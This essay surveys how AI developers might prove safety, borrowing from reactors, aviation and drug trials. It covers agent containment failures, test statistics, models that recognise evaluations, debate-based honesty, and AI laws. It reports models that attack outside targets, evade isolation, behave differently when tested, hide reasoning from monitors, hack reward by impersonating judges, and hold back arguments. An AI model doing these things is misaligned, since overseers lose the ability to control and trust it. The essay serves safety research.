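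Recent experience with containing AI agents is discouraging. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a METR report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents had communicated with one another, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them and the test assumed they were isolated. According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), researchers think better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

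In July 2026, a model in the UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) cybersecurity tests tried to get malicious code into software maintained by someone outside the test. The attempt did no real harm. AISI (2026) has since strengthened its isolation and monitoring, and says that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected. Reactor designers take the same approach when they assume that a pump will fail to start.

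Research could greatly narrow this gap for AI that works inside a container on problems whose answers people or computers can check. For an AI that is free to run a company, the lack of a bounded envelope is permanent, because the owner is paying for that freedom. The commenter who proposed the contained systems also said that such a future would need better coordination than exists now. Byrnes points to the enormous profits available to whoever builds uncontained systems. More capable systems make the problem worse because they can find ways out that the container's designers did not foresee, and because people will want to give them broader work.

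### A model that predicts behaviour outside the tests

The solar probe's engineers could test their instrument against heat and radiation on Earth, and they understood the physics well enough to predict how it would behave in the sun's atmosphere, where they could not test it.

Clinical researchers often don't know how a drug works, and doctors have used many drugs for years before anyone did. A trial can still give a good estimate of a drug's effect on patients like those who took part. An AI developer can likewise rely on test results without understanding how a system works, when the tasks it is used for closely resemble those in the test. One commenter on Byrnes's essay therefore proposes first making AI very reliable at narrow tasks, with a success rate of perhaps 99.99 per cent, just as car makers build safe vehicles without solving every problem that traffic causes.

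Byrnes compares this to a plan for safe cars that covers only a dry, warm, indoor track at under 10 kilometres an hour. A car could be 99.99 per cent reliable there and still fail nearly every time at high speed in cold rain. He uses "reliability" for working consistently under a fixed set of conditions and "robustness" for continuing to work when conditions change. He thinks language models are much better at reliability than at robustness.

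Defenders of gradual testing reply that if AI improves in small steps, as Google DeepMind assumes, developers can correct each model before they build the next. Byrnes objects that if you feared a nuclear bomb might ignite the atmosphere, it would not help to test one a tenth as powerful, then one twice as powerful as that, and so on. Manhattan Project physicists did consider this danger, and they relied on calculations showing that a fire in the air would lose heat faster than it produced it.

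The example fits only dangers that give no sign until they are complete. AI systems have given signs, including the attack on Hugging Face, and developers have changed their practices in response. But knowing whether small failures reliably come before large ones would take a theory that nobody has. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as one limitation of its own argument that abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

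As far as anyone knows, research could narrow this gap. A useful theory would have to predict, in numbers, how a model behaves in conditions that nobody used to develop the theory, though it would not have to explain every weight in the network. OpenAI attempted something like this for ordinary conversations when it registered forecasts for GPT-5.4, but the forecasts did not convincingly beat an assumption of no change, so much work remains. Developers could learn more from such attempts by registering forecasts for conditions that differ increasingly from their tests and recording how quickly the errors grow.

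The difficulty is greater for superhuman systems. The most important thing to predict is what they would do with a real opportunity to take power, and nobody can safely give them one as an experiment. On some of their other work, people could not check the prediction because they would not know the right answer.

### Enough data on failures

Suppose a system fails at random, at a constant average rate of λ times an hour. The chance that it runs for *n* hours without failing is e<sup>−λ*n*</sup>, which falls to 5 per cent when λ is (ln 20)/*n*, or about 3/*n*. After *n* hours without a failure, a tester can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below 3/*n*. To show that a system fails catastrophically less than once in a billion hours, as the rules for airliners require, the tester would need three billion hours without such a failure, or about 340,000 years. One failure during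 the test would raise this to about 4.7 billion hours.

AI developers cannot calculate the rate from the failure rates of parts, as aircraft makers do, because a neural network's weights do not wear out one at a time. But they can run many copies of a model at once, and a million copies working continuously would accumulate three billion hours in 125 days.

Those hours would be weaker evidence than they appear. They cover only the conditions in which the copies worked. If a model would misbehave only when it had a real chance to take control of something important, billions of hours of answering customers' emails would not reveal it. Attackers also differ from random faults because they search for the input that makes the model fail, and Byrnes notes that nobody has yet made a language model that can resist every jailbreak. A developer that replaces its model every few months has to start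 counting hours again, unless it can show that the new model is similar enough for the old one's record to apply.

The formula also assumes that somebody notices every failure. If people never notice some kind of failure, no number of hours is enough.

One commenter on Byrnes's essay thinks redundancy could help, because if 99.9 per cent of the AI systems in a data centre are aligned, the task becomes more like the old problem of building reliable institutions from unreliable people. But redundancy helps much less when the systems share weaknesses. If three AI monitors each miss one attack in 1,000, and their mistakes are independent, all three will miss the same attack only once in a billion times. If one attack in 10,000 exploits a weakness they share, all three will miss at least one in 10,000, which is 100,000 times as many. Copies of one model share their weaknesses, and the 1,200 agents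 that OpenAI failed to isolate show that separate copies may also work together.

Another commenter would rely on a switch that cuts the power to the data centre and has no connection to any network. Such a switch is much simpler than an AI, and engineers can test thousands of them and measure how often they stick, so the usual statistics apply. The switch would be a good backup, but someone would have to realise in time that it was needed, and it would not stop a copy of the AI running elsewhere.

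High reliability is also expensive. A commenter who has worked on large cloud computing systems reports that beyond about 99.9 per cent, each further step costs far more than the one before. Engineers also have to leave out features they cannot prove correct and make changes more slowly. The commenter expects competitors to overtake any AI company that accepts these limits. Yet a model that handles a million requests a day will make 100 mistakes a day even if it is right 99.99 per cent of the time.

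Research cannot change the arithmetic behind the three billion hours, but it could provide a theory that supports the same claim with fewer tests. Developers can also make a weaker claim. Three million failure-free hours are enough to support a limit of one failure in a million hours, which may be acceptable when a person can reverse the damage. A single failure of a superhuman system could do more harm, so the acceptable rate would be lower, and people would probably miss more of the failures they were trying to count.

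### A subject that does not respond to being tested

A bridge sags by the same amount whether or not engineers are measuring it. But patients may feel better simply because they think they are getting a new drug, and pilots in a simulator expect something to go wrong. A machine can also respond to being tested if somebody designs it to. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software recognised emissions tests and fully cleaned the exhaust only during them. Researchers helped to expose this by measuring emissions on the road. An AI model can learn to recognise tests during training, so nobody has to program such a response.

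In 96 per cent of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on findings that AISI published on 2 December. Testers can therefore no longer assume that a model is unaware of being tested. The figure comes from one model and one test, though, and a model that considers the possibility may still behave as it would elsewhere.

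The LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) separates awareness, which is whether a model recognises a test, from invariance, which is whether it behaves the same either way. A fully invariant model could recognise every test without making any of them less useful. In Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2, an AI judge found that awareness of being tested affected a substantive choice in 43 per cent of transcripts, up from 36 per cent for Opus 5.5. The judge relied on an investigator that examined the model's internal activity, so the figure can include suspicions that the model never wrote down. As cheema complains, Anthropic says little about whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

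Models can also make the opposite mistake. In reconstructions of AISI's July incident, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that Mythos 5 often decided for invalid reasons that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results. The paper therefore advises testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model seems to think nothing is real.

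If a model recognises that it is being tested, meeting the pre-registered pass mark is weaker evidence of how it will behave in deployment. A failure still counts, whether or not the model recognised the test.

Developers can narrow the gap by giving a model the same tasks with and without obvious signs of a test and publishing the difference. If the model broke a rule in 2 per cent of the obvious tests and 6 per cent of the disguised ones, readers would know to distrust the lower figure. OpenAI's method of replaying real conversations can also make tests harder to recognise. Anthropic asks Claude in its constitution to behave consistently whether or not it thinks someone is testing it, but developers need disguised tests to find out whether it does.

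Clinical researchers can hide which pill is real by making the two pills look identical, but an AI tester has to imitate a whole working environment, which gets harder as models get better at spotting flaws in the imitation. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that help people monitor AI are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues say in the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), that some are weakening faster than they had anticipated. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI has also found that its agents write down noticeably less of their reasoning when they know that a monitor is watching.

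AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially for misbehaviour that is hard to hide or takes a lot of reasoning. But disguised tests may stop working altogether for superhuman systems, because testers would have to fool a system that is better than they are at recognising deception. They would then need to rely more on evidence that does not depend on fooling the model, such as its internal activity or its record in real use.

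## Practices AI developers could adopt, with a worked example

A developer can publish a dated list of its assumptions today without any theory of how its model will behave in new situations, but it needs such a theory to honestly publish a yearly probability of catastrophe. Most of the practices from reactors, aircraft and clinical trials require more theory than the list and less than the probability.

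### Practice by practice

| Practice | Source | What it needs to work | Does AI meet the need? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listed assumptions | All three fields | People who know what their argument relies on | Yes. Anthropic listed 13 in its sabotage pilot. | Adopt now |
| Named hazards | Reactors | A systematic search, within known conditions of use | Partly. General-purpose models have no fixed use. | Adopt in weaker form: publish the list without calling it complete |
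| Numerical criteria for test results | Reactors, aircraft | Known right answers, and a reason to think the score matters | Partly. The link between scores and later behaviour is weak. | Adopt in weaker form: provisional pass marks, fixed before the test |
| Numerical limits on the chance of catastrophe | Reactors, aircraft | Plenty of failure data, or a theory that predicts rare failures | No | Not yet |
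| Agreed means of compliance | Aircraft | Someone with the knowledge and authority to reject weak evidence | Partly. Outside assessors have knowledge but little authority. | Adopt in weaker form: agree the evidence with an assessor |
| Change rules | Reactors | A written baseline to compare changes with | Yes. Leading developers have published safety frameworks. | Adopt now |
| Dated version histories | Trials | A record that the developer cannot alter | Yes. Public repositories already exist. | Adopt now |
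| Deviation reports | Trials, aircraft software | A plan precise enough to reveal departures from it | Yes, for planned tests | Adopt now |
| Independent acceptance | Reactors, aircraft | Judges with full access, no stake and the power to refuse | Partly. Access is improving, but the power is missing. | Adopt in weaker form: publish the outsiders' verdict before release |
| Stopping rules | Trials | A measure that worsens before serious harm happens | Partly. Monitors can detect some breaches early. | Adopt in weaker form: stop after specified events |

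The practices that developers could adopt now have few downsides beyond some embarrassment, and developers already follow parts of them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared the frameworks that 12 companies had published by December 2025. All 12 described how they would update their frameworks, nine defined thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and eight gave conditions for halting development.

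An AI developer can usually satisfy the update section of its own plan by posting a new version. It could get closer to the nuclear industry's test for changes by promising that no change that loosens a criterion will take effect until an outside reviewer has published an opinion on it.

Stopping rules work best when harm builds up gradually. For example, a clinical trial's monitoring committee can count heart attacks while there is still time to stop the trial. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for suspected security breaches works similarly for events that a monitor can see. Nobody knows of an equally reliable early sign that a model is hiding its goals.

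### How debate could keep an AI honest

Debate makes a good worked example because researchers have already split the argument for it into testable claims. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical AI agent that does research inside an AI company and is slightly better at it than people. Developers send it a question in a datacentre with no outside connection. It works for perhaps 12 hours, doing what would take a person one or two weeks, and returns a paper. The developers then wipe the datacentre. They worry mainly that the agent will sabotage the research, for example by faking results.

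To make the agent honest, the developers train two copies of it to debate. One copy defends an answer by breaking it into smaller claims, and the other estimates how likely each claim is to be true. The copies then pick a claim they disagree about and break it down further, repeating this until the remaining dispute is simple enough for a person to judge. Training rewards the winner. People are too slow to judge every debate, so a model trained to imitate them does most of the judging.

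Checking every claim in an argument, along with all the claims that support it, would take far too long. Buhl and colleagues compare debate to the board game Go, where one game between strong players is evidence about which moves were best, even though it is only one of countless possible games. Similarly, if both debaters are strong, the one branch of the argument they debate is evidence about who would have won the complete argument.

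The safety argument rests on four claims:

1. Training has taught both debaters to play nearly as well as possible.
2. When they play that well, the agent is wrong in no more than a small fraction of cases, ε′.
3. Continued training during use keeps the error rate below a slightly larger fraction, ε.
4. An agent with error rate ε cannot cause unacceptable harm in this setting.

The first claim fails if a debater avoids trying certain strong arguments, so that training never rewards them. Researchers call this exploration hacking. The second claim fails if a debater can win with an obfuscated argument, which contains a flaw that neither side can find in a reasonable time. It also fails if the judges make systematic mistakes, since training would then teach the debaters to exploit those mistakes. Buhl and colleagues expect reliable human judgement to be one of the hardest parts to secure.

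### What recent debate experiments found

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 participants. Each participant chose between a true and a false statement about a little-known technology, such as mirror life, then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. About half the participants started with a mistaken general belief about the topic.

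In the main experiment, debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent, while the simplest alternative, reading a single AI's case for one answer, did not help. Even with debate, the judges were not far above the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Combining several judges in a weighted vote worked better, raising accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent. When AI models judged, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, though that fall could be due to chance.

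A debater can also win by manipulating the judge. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people read AI debates about who was guilty in a detective story. In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical trick, such as needless jargon, extra length or a logical fallacy. The tricks moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether or not it accused the real culprit.

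The team pre-registered the hypothesis, but none of the four tricks had a significant effect by itself. The team also kept only debates in which the trick swayed at least one AI judge, so typical jargon may have a smaller effect. But an AI trained on thousands of verdicts could discover better tricks.

Some evidence suggests that honesty has an advantage. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) found that models were most persuasive when they defended what they believed, although their arguments for the other side could be more elaborate.

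The strongest result in favour of debate comes from training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained a model to solve maths problems, with a weaker AI as the judge. Without an opponent, the model learned to fool the judge, and its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. Less than a third of the way through training, about 90 per cent of its solutions contained text impersonating the judge or a critic.

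When the team added a critic rewarded for showing that the solution was wrong, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Peak accuracy rose from 72.6 to 74.7 per cent, closing 45 per cent of the gap to the 77.3 per cent the model reached when a program checked its answers. Accuracy also stayed at its peak, which matters more than the small gain because developers have no answer key to tell them when to stop training on most research questions.

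However, the critic needed a word limit. Without one, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will lead to judge hacking unless developers restrict the players. They also cite *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), which reports that debate without further training helps only if the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

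### An advance statement for debate

The statement below is for an imaginary developer that wants to use the research agent from the sketch. Every figure is illustrative except the 12-hour run, which comes from the sketch. The third column shows whether a developer could fill in the line today, and the last column shows what happens to that line if the agent is far more capable than people.

| Question | The developer's statement | Today | Superhuman agent |
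|---|---|---|---|
| What do its authors claim? | In any one run, no more than 2 of the agent's 200 decisions are wrong. | Needs a milestone | Blank |
| Under which conditions? | The agent answers factual questions about AI research. It works for 12 hours in a sealed datacentre, which staff then wipe. | Number available | Number available, but the agent may get out |
| | The agent is at most slightly better than the best human researchers. | Needs a milestone | Not met, so the claim lapses |
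| Against which hazards? | False results, malicious code in the output, and escape. Papers that mislead without a false statement are outside the claim. | Words available | Blank for hazards that people cannot foresee |
| By what method will they show it? | Two copies debate each decision. Trained staff judge a sample, and a model that imitates them judges the rest. | Words available | Words available |
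| | Tests show that neither debater is holding back strong arguments. | Needs a milestone | Needs a milestone |
| | A proof shows that obfuscated arguments lose, and that small errors in the debaters' estimates do not change the outcome. | Needs a milestone | Needs a milestone |
| What result counts as pass or fail? | After reading debates, staff accept no more than 12 of 400 wrong answers and at least 320 of 400 right ones. | Number available | Blank, because nobody has the answers |
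| | Known rhetorical tricks help a dishonest debater by no more than 2 percentage points. | Number available | Blank for tricks that nobody knows |
| | Training stops if the judges' reliability score on solved problems falls by more than 0.05. | Number available | Blank for problems that nobody can solve |
| | Experts trying to sabotage a paper cannot do it with fewer than 10 wrong decisions. | Number available | Blank, because the agent may find a shorter way |
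| Who judges? | An outside evaluator writes the test questions, keeps them secret and can reject the result. | Words available | Words available |
| How may people change the statement? | In writing, with a date and a reason, before the first test. After that the limits stand, and the developer reports deviations within 30 days. The statement lapses if the agent gets new tools. | Number available | Number available |

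If staff accept 12 of 400 wrong answers, the evaluator can be 95 per cent confident that they would accept fewer than 5 per cent in the long run, on questions of the same kind. The test also sets a minimum for accepting right answers, because a judge who rejected everything would otherwise pass. A developer can set these thresholds and still fail to meet them. The judges in the experiment by Carro and colleagues would have failed badly. They were members of the public reading short debates about unfamiliar subjects, so an AI company's own researchers might do better, but nobody should assume so.

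Checking the limit on rhetorical tricks would take a large study. Liu and colleagues measured the effect to within about 5.7 points. Measuring it to within 2 points would take about eight times as many people, or roughly 2,900.

The reliability score, which Kenton and colleagues used to detect judge hacking, compares the judge's verdicts with the right answers. A score of 1 means perfect judgement and 0 means no better than guessing. The score is useful in a stopping rule because it can fall while the model's rewards are still rising.

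### The research milestones

The claim limits the errors in each run because a low average error rate could hide sabotage. Buhl and colleagues propose calculating how many bad decisions an agent is likely to make in a run and comparing this with the number it would need for sabotage. Suppose 1 per cent of decisions are wrong, so that a run of 200 has two errors on average. If the errors were independent, ten or more would occur in only about one run in 25,000. But an agent could concentrate its errors, making ten in every fifth run and none in the others, and still average 1 per cent. Debate training is meant to limit the average, so someone still has to find a way to limit the errors in each run.

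As a second safeguard in the sketch, the finished paper goes through several more debates, and the developer uses it only if it wins them all. If each debate let a false paper through 20 per cent of the time, independently of the others, five debates would let through about one in 3,000 false papers. But if the judges all tended to miss the same errors, the extra debates would add little protection.

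Exploration hacking is the largest gap. One idea in the sketch is to keep one debater fixed and train its opponent further. If the fixed debater still wins about as often, that is some evidence that it was not holding back. A developer could turn this into an acceptance criterion once researchers had shown that the test catches models trained to hold back. Buhl and colleagues also had no evidence for stability, the property that small errors in the debaters' estimates leave the result unchanged. In their preferred version of debate, an unstable question gets no answer, so instability would make the agent less useful but not less safe.

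Even if the developer reached every milestone, the statement would cover only work where serious harm would take many mistakes. If one wrong decision could cause a disaster, retraining the agent afterwards would be too late. Buhl and colleagues accept this limit and judge the whole argument "not strong with current techniques". They hope developers could use a contained agent for the alignment research that later systems will need. The developer could not cite the statement as a reason to let the same agent run a company.

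### Who could hold a developer to it

Several laws and proposals already require some kind of advance statement from large AI developers. They differ most in who chooses the pass mark and what happens if nobody has shown the model is safe.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the pass mark? | Who checks? | What can stop a model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice and AI Act | The developer, using measurable risk tiers | The developer, with the European Commission able to run its own evaluation | The Commission can restrict access to the EU market. |
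| California's SB 53 | The developer | The developer, but the state can sue | Nothing in the law. The state can seek fines. |
| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | The developer, within federal minimum requirements | Licensed outside evaluators, for the largest developers | A temporary order from the Secretary of Commerce |
| Anthropic's draft bill | The developer. The government may not set safety standards. | Outside evaluators who certify themselves | A federal court order |
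| US reactor licence | The regulator | The regulator | The plant cannot start until the regulator agrees. |

Developers can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by signing the Code of Practice or by other means. According to the text quoted by METR, signatories must define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached. The tiers mainly describe what a model can do, but signatories may add other suitable measures, which could include the limit of 12 wrong answers in 400. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

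SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, so a developer that put the debate statement in its framework would break the law if it ignored the limits it had set. In the text reproduced by CounselStack, a legal database, the law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. It sets no maximum probability for such an event.

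The main federal proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bipartisan bill introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives. It went to two committees on 23 July (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026), and OpenAI has endorsed it (CBS News, *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*).

Under the bill, evaluators would supply much of the advance statement. To get a licence, they would have to submit the benchmarks, measures and methods they planned to use, and a new official in the Commerce Department would have to find the plan adequate. Evaluators who departed seriously from their plans would lose their licences. Of the AI proposals, this comes closest to aviation's agreed means of compliance. In the debate example, the evaluator's plan could include the 400 wrong answers and the limit of 12.

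The bill's overall standard is much vaguer. Under it, safeguards are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The bill gives no method for weighing one against the other, and a developer that expects its model to cure several diseases could use this test to justify a very large risk.

The power to block a model is also narrow. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, first for 45 days and then for renewable periods of 90 days. If the developer objected, the Secretary would have to justify the order.

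Anthropic's draft bill, which leaked in October, would make blocking harder. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026) reports that the government could act if a model imminently threatened more than 50 people or $1 billion in damage. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) explains that the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would rule "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. The court would have to consider how a block would harm the developer and the public, but the draft does not mention the harm from leaving the model in use.

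Hashim also quotes the lawyer Charlie Bullock, who warns that unlicensed auditors would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. But Hashim credits the draft with better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security, escaped models and automated research. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic promised to revise the bill after the criticism.

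A licence requires the applicant to show that a system is safe before using it. A reactor, for example, stays off until someone has shown that it can survive a broken pipe. Under the AI laws and both bills, a model whose safety nobody has established can usually stay in use until someone shows that it is dangerous. It makes sense to put the burden of proof on the developer, who knows the most about the model.

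But a licensing body needs an agreed standard of evidence for alignment, and none exists. Without one, it would have to refuse every advanced model or rely on its own judgement, and the FAA's experience with Boeing shows how easily a regulator can come to depend on the company it oversees. A licence for a limited use would be more practical. A regulator could approve the sealed research agent on the evidence in the debate statement and require a new application before the developer connected it to the internet.

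### What binding statements would cost

Binding statements could easily become paperwork that does little for safety. After a Royal Air Force Nimrod was lost over Afghanistan in 2006 with all 14 people on board, an official review criticised the aircraft's safety case as a paper exercise. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) recommends that AI developers use safety cases, but it cites the review and concedes that industries have adopted them because they seem sensible, without robust evidence that they work.

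*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites research that found "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable facts beneath formal compliance in Japan before Fukushima. A longer statement would not have helped Tepco, whose engineers had already calculated the higher wave. A short statement with a few results that could really come out wrong is harder to fill in without thinking. Readers can also check whether such statements ever lead a developer to change anything.

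Binding criteria also give developers a reason to make them lenient, because a company that could be fined for breaking its framework will want limits it is sure to meet. In the debate example, it might allow staff to accept 100 of the 400 wrong answers. Publishing the latest result next to each limit would let readers see that the company had left itself plenty of room. The EU rule that at least one tier must lie beyond the current model helps a little, but a developer can still set that tier too far beyond the model to matter.

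A detailed plan can also tie a developer to a poor method, as OpenAI's 2023 list of methods might have done. Google DeepMind's team learned that critics need a word limit only by trying debate without one, so a plan fixed beforehand would probably have left the limit out. The limit also leaves critics less room to explain subtle errors. A criterion such as how many wrong answers staff accept largely avoids tying the developer to a method, because it applies whether staff use debate, another AI's critique or a method not yet invented. But a test can become obsolete, so the statement needs a review date.

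The hardest drawback to avoid is that a competitor with no public commitments can release its model while a more careful company is still explaining why 14 wrong answers got through. Kierans and colleagues argue that making no commitments is also legally risky, because American courts judge negligence by which precautions were reasonable, even if nobody in the industry was taking them. In a 1932 case, a court held a tugboat's owner liable for lost cargo because the boat had no working radio receiver, although most tugs had none. Once a few AI developers publish criteria and test themselves against them, a court could ask why another did not.

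Kierans and colleagues also suggest limiting the liability of developers that earn a safety certificate, as US law limits the nuclear industry's liability for accidents. That would reward careful companies, but the public would bear any losses above the limit. Lawsuits also come after the harm, and no company could pay for a large enough catastrophe. Requiring every large developer to publish its criteria would deal more directly with competitors that don't publish theirs, at least in the countries that adopted the rule.
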